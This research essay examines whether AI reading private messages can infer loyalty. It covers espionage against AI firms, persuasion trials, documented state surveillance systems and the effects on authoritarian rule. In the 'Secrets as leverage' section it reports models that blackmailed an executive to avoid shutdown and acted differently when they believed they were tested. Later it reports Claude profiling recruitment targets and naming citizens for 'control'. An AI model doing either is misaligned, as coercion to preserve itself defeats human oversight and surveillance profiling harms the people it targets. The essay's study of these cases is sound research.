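That account rests on experts' judgement, with no number of cases and no comparison between approaches made with and without AI. There is better evidence that the targeting is growing. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports on a New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, which found that foreign spies were targeting American AI companies more often and more aggressively. The investigation named China, Russia and Persian Gulf states, along with corporate competitors. AEI's *China's LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint bulletin about China's use of professional networking sites. Such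 sites show part of a person's network to anyone who looks.

InternetUA lists warning signs that include an unusual interest in the target's colleagues, repeated "chance" meetings and requests to keep the contact secret. Requests that slowly become more improper are the most dangerous. The suggested defence is a workplace where people can report a strange contact without embarrassment. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other firms now train their staff to recognise such approaches.

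### Secrets as leverage

In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of an email account at an invented company. The messages revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Without being told to, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

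The experiment tested how models behave when something threatens them or their goals. It also showed that these models could connect two facts about a person, recognise that one gave them power over him, and write a threat using that fact. The inference was easy, though, because the researchers had planted the affair in a small set of emails and put the important facts close together. They acknowledge that this may have nudged the models towards using those facts. Claude Opus 4 also made the threat 55 percent of the time when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it stated that it was being tested.

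A model can also find such a secret in a real archive. Carlini and colleagues' model found an affair in an Enron employee's mail. Neither study measured whether the threat would work. The executive was fictional and never had to decide whether to give in, and nobody contacted the Enron employee. A real target might confess, call the police or ignore the message.

Accuracy also matters more for leverage than for impersonation. If a model took Omar's joke about his "work wife" literally, a threat to expose an affair would give him little to fear and good reason to alert the company. A false accusation could still hurt him if other people believed it, and someone who only wanted to cause a quarrel might not care whether it was true. No published trial appears to have tested whether knowing about a real quarrel makes it easier to turn two people against each other.

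### Does personal data make arguments more persuasive?

Trials of AI persuasion have mostly used facts about a person's background. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants moved towards its side by 81 percent compared with a human opponent who had none, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 percent. Without it, GPT-4 wasn't significantly more persuasive than a person.

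Larger trials have found much smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested GPT-4's political messages on 8,587 people and found that tailoring them to the reader's background and politics gave no significant advantage. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Personalisation moved opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, had a much larger effect.

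Knowing someone's relationships may help a manipulator more than knowing background facts does. Many people share Omar's age, sex and job, and they don't all find the same arguments convincing. His messages contain facts specific to him, such as whose requests he puts first and whom he feels he has let down. Background facts can change what a message argues, while knowledge of a relationship can also change who it seems to come from. In the persuasion trials, the model or opponent was always a stranger.

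The two studies also measure different outcomes. Someone discussing taxes with a chatbot weighs arguments, and a good argument may work on most people without tailoring, whereas the recipient of an email asking them to open a file mostly has to decide whether the sender is genuine. Hackenburg and colleagues' result of less than one point therefore doesn't predict the 56-point gap at Indiana University, or vice versa.

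But the phishing results don't prove that private messages are valuable either. The Indiana researchers needed only one friend's name, which they got from a public page. If a name produces most of the effect, an attacker who had read years of someone's messages might gain little more. Czybik and colleagues found that longer profiles brought fewer clicks, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

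### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people are more likely to do what a manipulator wants when the manipulator uses relationships that a model inferred from their real private messages. Such a test would have to randomly assign people to three groups and send everyone the same harmless request from the same apparent sender. The messages making the request would draw on public information alone for the first group, public information and the model's account of the person's relationships for the second, and public information and the person's own account for the third. Comparing the second group with the first would show how much the information from private messages increased compliance, and comparing it with the third would show how much the model's mistakes reduced compliance.

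The test would have to be fairly large. If public information alone got 10 percent of people to comply, the test would need about 680 people per group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 15 percent.

Ethics is a bigger obstacle to a field test than size. Francia and colleagues used a survey because running one would have meant sending highly personalised deceptive messages to real workplaces. Volunteers could agree in advance to receive test messages at some point over several months, much as the German university's staff knew that test emails were coming. But the model would also use the names and words of their friends and colleagues, who would have to agree too.

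## Which governments and employers already analyse messages in this way?

The best-documented case is in Xinjiang, in western China, where police have detained people because of whom they spoke to on the phone or were related to. More recent evidence suggests that Israel, Iran and Mali have built or used AI tools that search calls, messages or social media for suspects, and that people working for the Chinese state have used American chatbots for similar work. In the United States, political appointees reportedly warned managers at one agency that AI was searching staff messages for hostility to President Trump, but nobody has confirmed it.

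Outsiders know much more about what these systems collect than about how often they are right. Most of the cases came to light through leaks, unnamed insiders or AI companies' accounts of customers they had banned, and almost none of these disclosures includes an error rate.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data on everyone in Xinjiang, where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live, and flags people for officials to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examines the phone app that officials use with the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it to find out what instructions officials receive through it.

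The platform links each person's identity number to details such as their height and the colour of their car. It tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and draws on records of electricity use, petrol stations and parcels. The app lists 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Viber, and instructs officers to investigate people whose relatives have a new phone number or foreign links.

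The rule about new phone numbers could by itself flag a large part of the population. If 5 percent of people get a new number each year and everyone has ten relatives, the chance that at least one of a person's relatives got a new number in a given year is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent.

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to somebody else. The evidence about the app is strong because it comes from the program itself. But the researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they couldn't see how the central system analysed the data. They wrote to CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the platform, and to HBFEC, which developed the app, but had received no reply when they published.

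Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom officials had sent to "political education" camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. The platform had flagged most of them for their relationships or communications, or because they were related to, travelled with or stayed with someone the authorities considered suspicious. It flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it. Officials had recorded the length of the four calls to the second.

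Officials cited terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 200 people on the list but accused none of them of violence. Roughly four in five were detained because they were related to someone who had downloaded or shared forbidden material or who was already in detention.

The list is probably genuine. Radio Free Asia received it from an anonymous source, and Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official blacklist, about the same rate as for an earlier leaked list. A search for court verdicts on 20 people whose crimes are included in the list found none, but the public database of verdicts is far from complete.

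However, the list isn't a reliable record of what the software inferred. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that the authorities set quotas for arrests, so he and his colleagues began to arrest drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who argued, and accused them of extremism. Later, when the platform sent them more alerts than they could check, they asked leading questions and reported that everything was fine. Officials could therefore give a flag too much weight or none, depending on how many arrests they needed. The Chinese authorities say that the technology targets criminals "with precision".

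Officials have also used the platform's data to screen applicants for police jobs, pick out model Communist Party members and choose "politically reliable" people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. These uses come closer to a loyalty test than the detentions do. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of another region with a large Muslim population, for nearly $43 million. It is unclear how the authorities use it there.

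### Intercepted Palestinian conversations

The Xinjiang platform relies mainly on metadata and other records of people's behaviour, while Israel's military also has a vast store of intercepted conversations. In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was training a large language model on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Ordinary conversations, such as a parent arranging to meet someone outside a school, were useful because the internet contains little spoken Arabic.

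The project almost certainly exists. Three Israeli security sources confirmed it, and an officer who said he led it had described it at a public conference in Tel Aviv. He recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, his colleagues imagined AI agents that would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. But the unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether the army had begun to use it.

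Ori Goshen, joint head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project as reservists. He told the reporters that an officer could ask such a model whether two people had ever met, but warned that the answers often make no sense.

According to the investigation's sources, the army already used smaller language models to transcribe and translate calls and to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. It also used them to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during raids. Commanders who knew no Arabic could now search the intercepted material themselves and choose people to arrest. One source said a commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month.

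Anger predicted insider risk poorly in Enron's emails, and it is presumably much more common under a military occupation than in an office. But several sources said that a vague suspicion was often enough to hold a Palestinian without trial, and that they worried more about the number of arrests than about the models' accuracy. If almost anyone's messages contain something that could justify an arrest, a more accurate model might just lead to more arrests.

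The army's spokesperson would not answer specific questions but said that professionals follow a rigorous process to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. The only error rate in the investigation, reportedly 10 percent, is for a different program, Lavender, which the army used in Gaza to list tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. If that means one in ten people listed was not a militant, a list of 20,000 would include 2,000 wrong names. If it means the program wrongly flagged one in ten civilians, the share of wrong names could be far higher. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the army's digital tools in Gaza apparently rely on systematic surveillance of all of Gaza's residents.

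Unit 8200 reportedly began storing intercepted Palestinian calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2022, and eventually held thousands of terabytes of them there, according to Lawfare. Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. The company examined only its own business records, not the ministry's files, so its review supports the claims about storage and the use of AI but can't show what anyone inferred from the calls.

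### Chinese users of American chatbots

AI companies are a useful new source of evidence because they can see what their customers ask for. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, whose users wrote sales pitches for a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the product searched social media for calls to attend human rights demonstrations and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. One user had ChatGPT correct the product's code, which mostly relied on a small Llama model from Meta. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the product.

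OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two more plans. One user asked ChatGPT for promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would look for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, who OpenAI thought probably had government connections, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. Neither user had ChatGPT do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not verify that any government had used either tool. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes further accounts, also probably Chinese, whose users sought help designing monitoring systems.

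These plans concern public posts and travel records, not private messages. They show what people hoped to sell or build, but are poor evidence that the products work.

The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are more advanced. In one, someone aligned with the Chinese government used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse conversations they had collected from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. They wanted to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. Claude matched people's accounts across platforms, mapped their networks and profiled those who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the user didn't speak, and translated the replies as they arrived.

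This is the clearest known attempt to use a language model to find disloyal people from their conversations. Anthropic could see the requests and the answers, so there is good evidence of what the user tried to do, but it has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. It is also unknown whether the people Claude picked out were really disillusioned. The user looked especially for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese police could threaten. Family ties are easier to verify than disillusionment, and a recruiter who can threaten someone's family has less need to judge that person's loyalty correctly.

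Other Chinese users worked mostly with public material. According to Anthropic, a religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts is now one office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures included a heading for anything that could serve as leverage. In another case, a user linked to the security services got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive interview. Claude had refused an earlier request from the same user.

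Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). AI companies can see only what happens on their own services, and Klein said that some users switch to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hinder them. The published cases are therefore probably a small, unrepresentative sample.

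### Mali, Iran and Russia

Mali's system comes closest to running a language model on a whole country's phone traffic. Anthropic reports that one subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to write most of the software for Lakana 360, a platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform takes in call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them.

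The platform can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and check them against the national biometric register. It also infers secret meetings, though Anthropic doesn't explain how. This is difficult because location records can show that two phones were in the same place, but not that their owners had arranged to meet. A language model then writes a dossier on any phone number that an officer enters. The officer doesn't need to show a warrant, although Malian law requires a court order for some of these records.

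Claude helped build the platform but did not write the dossiers. The intelligence service runs the system on its own computers with other models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down. Anthropic has good evidence of the design because it could see the consultant's work. It has published no examples of the dossiers and no reply from the Malian government. Anyone outside the service might find it hard to discover a wrong inference in a dossier.

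In Iran, two units fed a shared case-management system called Arman. Each person's file had fields for beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab marked "action". Anthropic has high confidence that both units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies. One belonged to an organisation that claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. That unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse the network behind 155,216 tweets, from which it named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other had Claude build tools that linked phone numbers and messaging accounts to real people, including a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times. Anthropic also found signs that the units vetted candidates for official posts.

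Anthropic linked another, similar operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government. The operators had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram, after reading roughly 8,400 of his posts, and hold political conversations with his contacts. They then analysed 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Unlike the tweets, these conversations were private, and the people profiled apparently thought they were talking to someone they knew.

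The Russian case in the same report involves espionage abroad. Hackers whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that other investigators have tied to the Russian state, took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to an extra device. They exported conversations in bulk and suppressed read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice. Their targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic says the hackers used AI to steal and organise data, but doesn't describe any attempt to work out the officials' relationships, although the stolen chats would be well suited to that.

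### US federal employees

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to look for disloyalty in at least one agency. Two people told Reuters that Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency had warned managers that AI was monitoring Microsoft Teams and other communication software for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source had heard the same.

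None of these sources claimed to have seen the software, and Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using it. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to requests for comment. After publication, the EPA said it was looking at AI to improve administrative efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not directly address whether it was using AI to monitor staff. The Guardian and the newsletter What a Day reported similar warnings, including an email claiming that an AI tool analysed recordings of all EPA calls and virtual meetings. According to Common Dreams, the EPA denied recording meetings but again did not address the AI tool.

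Two organisations have since tried to obtain records that would settle the question. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, requested them from the EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and DOGE. PEER (2026), which supports public employees in environmental agencies, asked the EPA for any lists of keywords and any reports that score staff on "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment". In March 2026, PEER noted that the EPA had still not explained in detail how it configures its AI systems or whether it uses them in personnel decisions. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, says that IT staff at the State Department have described software that records individual keystrokes. Employees there fear the department will start feeding the recordings into AI tools.

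A search for hostile language would measure opinion rather than loyalty. One EPA manager reportedly warned staff to be careful about what they said, typed and did, and such a warning can affect people whether or not the software exists. Staff who follow it will leave less evidence of their real views, which would make any later analysis of their messages less reliable.

### Private employers

Companies can buy several kinds of software that analyse staff communications. Message-monitoring products search for words or patterns that suggest harassment, fraud or leaks. Insider-threat products combine these signals with records of file access and logins to give each employee a risk score. Organisational network analysis maps who works with whom, usually from email and calendar metadata or from surveys.

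Independent evidence supports organisational network analysis, at least for modest purposes, more than it supports insider-threat scoring. Email traffic at Microsoft matched the formal teams but not the reporting lines, so a consultant could reasonably use a map of email traffic to find two departments that never talk, but not to decide who really runs them. The insider-threat tools that MITRE tested did badly on real email, and the tests on simulated companies mostly detected theft.

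Employers already hold messages that they could analyse in this way. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, points out that Microsoft's compliance software records every exchange with its Copilot assistant and keeps the text where compliance staff can search it. These records may include an employee's job applications, health questions and complaints about a manager. But Illingworth knows of no proven case of an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into a company AI tool.

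In a recent British case, the telecoms company BT reviewed three months of Teams messages after a single report of misuse at a contact centre in Dundee, and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won unfair dismissal claims and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had "a completely closed mind". Illingworth mentions no use of AI in the review. A model could have read the messages much faster, but the managers would still have prejudged the case.

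### Demonstrated, reported and advertised

The table counts a use as demonstrated if code, leaked records or an AI company's logs show that people used the system, whether or not its conclusions were right. Mali falls into two categories because Anthropic saw the software being developed but has published no evidence from inside the intelligence service.

The weakest category includes a 2022 claim by an institute in Hefei, in eastern China, that it could measure Communist Party members' loyalty from facial and brain signals. Even a convincing demonstration of this would not have shown that messages reveal loyalty. The category also includes a product for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributes the product to S2T, a surveillance company, or someone acting for the company, and banned the account involved while the product was still a pilot.

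| Status | Case | What the operators wanted to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Xinjiang police platform | Who is untrustworthy, from relatives, calls and movements |
| Demonstrated | Profiling from WhatsApp and Telegram groups in Syria | Who is disillusioned or open to pressure |
| Demonstrated | Iranian security units | Who belongs to the opposition, from tweets |
| Demonstrated | People's Mojahedin | Psychological profiles, from private chats |
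| Design demonstrated, use reported | Mali's Lakana 360 | Secret meetings and personal dossiers, from phone traffic |
| Reported by several insiders | Israel's smaller language models | Who is angry or might attack, from intercepted conversations |
| Development confirmed, use unknown | Israel's large language model | Answers to questions about individuals |
| Reported second-hand, partly denied | AI monitoring at the EPA | Who is hostile to Trump or Musk |
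| Advertised or proposed | Qianyue, the social media "probe" and the Uyghur travel warning | Who is planning protests, posting political content or travelling |
| Advertised, in a pilot | S2T's platform | Political leanings, from social media |
| Advertised | Hefei institute | Party loyalty, from faces and brain signals |

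## Would it strengthen authoritarian rule?

It probably would, but more by helping rulers stop people from organising than by revealing who is secretly disloyal. No published study appears to have measured how AI that reads private messages affects a government's hold on power. The closest evidence comes from China and East Germany. In China, older digital surveillance led to more political arrests, and police facial recognition reduced unrest. In East Germany, human informers did lasting damage to trust.

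### Why rulers don't know who supports them

People who fear punishment hide their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran called publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold preference falsification. It creates a problem for rulers that another economist, Ronald Wintrobe, called the dictator's dilemma. The more harshly a ruler can punish disloyalty, the less anyone will admit to it, and the harder it becomes to tell real supporters from frightened ones.

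Hidden opinions also keep citizens from knowing how many others agree with them. Suppose ten people dislike the government. The first would protest alone, the second would join one other protester, the third would join two, and so on, so all ten protest. If the second person is slightly more cautious and would wait for two others, only the first protests. The ten are almost equally unhappy in both cases, so even an honest opinion poll would look almost the same in a quiet country as in one about to revolt. But a ruler who knew enough about each person could keep the other nine at home by arresting the first.

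Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that how rulers keep control depends on what they know about individuals. They can arrest the people most likely to organise protests, or they can win over the wider population with welfare and public services. A new hospital wins support even if the government doesn't know what each patient thinks, but to arrest organisers it has to know who they are. If a share p of the people arrested are real organisers, removing one organiser takes 1/p arrests on average, which is two arrests when p is 50 percent and 100 when it is 1 percent. Better information therefore makes repression cheaper, and Xu predicts that rulers who get it will arrest more people and spend less on welfare and public services.

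### What AI might add

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writes that sufficiently powerful AI could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It could then list everyone who disagrees with a government, even people who never say so openly, and "detect pockets of disloyalty forming" so that the government could crush them early. He worries most about China, but also about democracies, where a government might get around the usual safeguards because AI tools need so few people to run them.

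Some of these forecasts are more plausible than others. Reading everyone's messages is already affordable, and people forming an opposition group have to discuss their plans. Identifying people who keep their disagreement to themselves would be much harder. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, misclassified the politics of about one in five Reddit users, even though they had no reason to hide their views.

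Amodei also notes that autocracies depend on people to carry out orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. An informer may refuse to report a friend, or may invent a report about an enemy. Xu adds that a large secret police force can threaten the ruler. Software could replace many informers, but somebody would still have to arrest the people it identified. Alongside surveillance, Amodei fears armed drones that need no human soldiers. Rulers would still depend on officials to tell them the truth. In Xinjiang, officials who received more alerts than they could check reported that everything was fine.

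Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, any of whom could refuse, and AI systems could take over much of that work. The report is mainly about a small group taking control, and its concerns about loyalty are largely about AI systems built to obey one leader. It therefore supports the claim that rulers may come to need fewer loyal people better than the claim that they could identify them.

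Rulers have reason to look for wavering officials, and a model's flags are more likely to be right among senior officials than in the general population. Suppose 100 of 1,000 senior officials would join a coup. A model with 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate would flag 90 of them and 90 of the loyal officials, so half of its flags would be right. But a purge based on these flags would remove 90 loyal people from important jobs. It could also make the remaining officials wonder whether they would be safer under another ruler. Whoever ran the model would have great power over the other officials, and the ruler would have to trust that person without being able to rely on the model to check their loyalty.

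### Surveillance and arrests in China

Xu tested his prediction on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and included software that searched websites, forums and social media for keywords. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

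About 40 prefectures, which are groups of counties, had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared the two groups using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the early group) − (change in the later group).

This removes nationwide trends and permanent differences between counties. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 percent more in the early group. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gave a difference of 3.6 percent. Xu treats these figures as upper and lower bounds.

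The second phase added street cameras. To measure their effect, Xu used a database of political prisoners with 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. The cameras led counties in the pilot schemes to make about 0.1 more political arrests a year. The average county made 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. The increase remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest.

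Welfare and agricultural spending also grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, as the theory predicts. Xu estimates that the total shortfall in welfare, education and agricultural spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security. The counties therefore weren't just moving money from those budgets to security.

The comparison is imperfect because the ministry had given the early prefectures awards for excellent work, and such keen police departments might have won larger budgets anyway. However, spending in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Another limitation is that the prisoner database contains only cases that human rights organisations heard about.

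The study is good evidence that a government with better information about individuals arrests more of its opponents. It is weaker evidence about private messages, because the first phase involved searching public websites and the arrest figures come from the camera phase. The increase didn't come only from police reading what people wrote online, since the effect was still large when Xu excluded arrests for online activity, which were about a tenth of the total.

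### Facial recognition and protests

Arresting more people may not reduce protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether police AI in China reduces unrest. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts. Police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after local unrest. The technology's effect is hard to judge because police buy it where they expect trouble.

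The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, thunder, rain and other weather conditions affect whether it also breaks out locally. If facial recognition works, weather that favours unrest should cause less of it in places where the police already have more of the technology.

That is what Beraja and colleagues found. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in unrest-prone weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation above average, the effect was

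0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69,

or a quarter smaller. The same increase in a measure that combined AI with high-resolution cameras reduced the effect from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies had bought. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

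The police also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This somewhat supports the idea that AI lets rulers rely on fewer people, though the change falls far short of replacing all officers.

Facial recognition is easier than judging loyalty because police can check a match against a photograph, and the people a camera identifies at a protest have already turned up. A model that reads messages has to determine whether a complaint is part of a plan. If it could do that reliably, police could act before a protest began, and the effect on unrest might be larger than the one Beraja and colleagues measured. Otherwise, police would waste time on people who were only complaining. Beraja and colleagues say their results don't mean that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

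### East Germany's informers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used informers to judge citizens' loyalties. In the 1980s, around 1 percent of the population were unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied how Stasi surveillance affected people after the East German regime fell. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Each Stasi district office had its own surveillance strategy, while the central government in East Berlin made nearly all other policy. The number of informers could therefore change sharply at a district border while little else changed.

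People in counties with more informers later trusted strangers less and took less part in politics. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, a little over a third of the average, lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations and income by 84 euros a month, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Lichter and colleagues found that the loss of trust came before the economic harm, and that lower education explained much of that harm.

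The study doesn't show whether the informers helped the regime survive, because all of these outcomes date from after reunification. East Germany lasted about 40 years, but one of the densest informer networks in history did not prevent its collapse in 1989 and 1990. Identifying unhappy people was probably of limited use once there were so many of them.

Software that reads messages might damage trust less than informers do, because nobody has to betray a friend. That might be good for citizens, but it would also give them one less reason to object. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises a talk by Xu on an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. He found that both digital and in-person surveillance deter people from taking part in politics. He expects digital surveillance to spread quickly and meet little resistance because it is less intrusive.

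People's tolerance of surveillance may depend on what they think it is for. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments with over 2,000 people in China, covering four increasingly intrusive kinds of digital control, starting with cameras in public areas. Chen and Zhan argue that people weigh the benefits against the risks, and that the risks look different once people know the state intends to control them. Someone who accepts a camera at a station as protection against thieves may not accept software that reads family chats.

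### Does it matter if most of the flags are wrong?

One objection to these fears is that loyalty screening would make too many mistakes to be useful. Suppose a government screens a million people, of whom 1,000 are disloyal, using a model that correctly flags 90 percent of the disloyal people and wrongly flags 10 percent of the loyal ones. The model would flag 900 disloyal people and 99,900 loyal ones. Fewer than 1 percent of those flagged would be disloyal, and arresting them all would mean locking up about a tenth of the people screened.

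Few governments could do that for long. Indiscriminate repression can lower economic output and provoke foreign sanctions and public backlash, according to Xu's review of earlier research. Backlash alone could cancel out the gain. If only one in 100 of the wrongly flagged people turned against the government because of how it treated them, the government would have 999 new opponents, more than the 900 it had caught.

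But a government doesn't have to arrest everyone on the list. The flagged group is a tenth of the population and contains nine-tenths of the disloyal people, so it is a much better place to look than the whole country. The table shows what happens if investigators check the flagged people a second time, and then check those still flagged a third time, with the same error rates each time.

| Stage | Disloyal people remaining | Loyal people remaining | Share disloyal |
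|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After one check | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| After two checks | 810 | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| After three checks | 729 | 999 | 42% |

The table assumes that the errors in each check are independent, so the later checks would need new evidence, such as people's movements or an informer's testimony, rather than another reading of the same messages. Gathering that evidence brings back some of the cost and some of the dependence on people. Still, a secret police force would find it far more manageable to watch 10,800 people than a million.

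A government can also give flagged people a milder punishment than prison, even when the group is very large. Xu describes how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004. Officials across the bureaucracy got the list in a simple computer program. Other researchers found that the earnings of people identified as Chávez's opponents fell by 5 percent, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. These voters had opposed Chávez openly, so the government didn't have to guess their views.

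A model can also be wrong about nearly everyone it flags and still give people a strong reason to stay loyal. The deterrent is the extra risk of being flagged that disloyalty brings, which equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, a disloyal person has a 90 percent chance of being flagged and a loyal person has a 10 percent chance, so disloyalty adds 80 percentage points to the risk. That gap is the same whether one person in ten is disloyal or one in 100,000, although in the second case nearly everyone flagged would be loyal. If the model flagged 80 percent of loyal people, the gap would shrink to 10 points, and loyalty would offer little protection.

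Most people would not know how often the system was wrong, so a government that wanted only obedience might get much of the benefit of an accurate system by announcing one that barely worked.

### What people do when they know someone is reading

A model can infer disloyalty only from what people write, although the calculation above treats it as directly observable. The extra risk therefore gives people a reason to change their messages, even if they don't change their minds. If Omar and Lena, from the invented office, knew that Ruth read their chats, they could use the chat to arrange a Saturday outing with the children and discuss Thursday's deadline there, so that the archive would include the outing but not the discussion.

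Suppose half of the 1,000 disloyal people learn to write exactly like loyal ones. The model still flags 90 percent of the careless half but only 10 percent of the careful half, so its recall falls from 90 to 50 percent, while the number of false alarms stays the same. The people it now misses are probably the more dangerous ones, like the employees who plan quietly instead of complaining.

Retraining the model wouldn't easily solve this. The police would mostly have to train it on messages from people they had already caught, so it would get better at finding careless opponents. If it treated silence as suspicious, people would start to praise the government, and praise would stop being a useful sign of loyalty. In the game Diplomacy, future betrayers were unusually positive toward their victims. Wintrobe's dilemma would return in a new form, because the ruler would be relying on millions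 of messages that people wrote expecting the government to read them.

Xu accepts that repression can make people hide their views and so leave the government worse informed in the long run. He thinks governments can limit the problem by keeping most repression quiet, publicising a few cases as a warning, and concealing how they found the people involved. Surveillance that nobody notices collects more honest messages but frightens fewer people.

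The best evidence of adaptation in these studies is ambiguous. By 2017, Xu's camera counties were no longer arresting more political activists than other counties, as they had for at least four years. The police may have already imprisoned most of the dissidents, or people may have learned to hide. His data can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for how well the surveillance was working.

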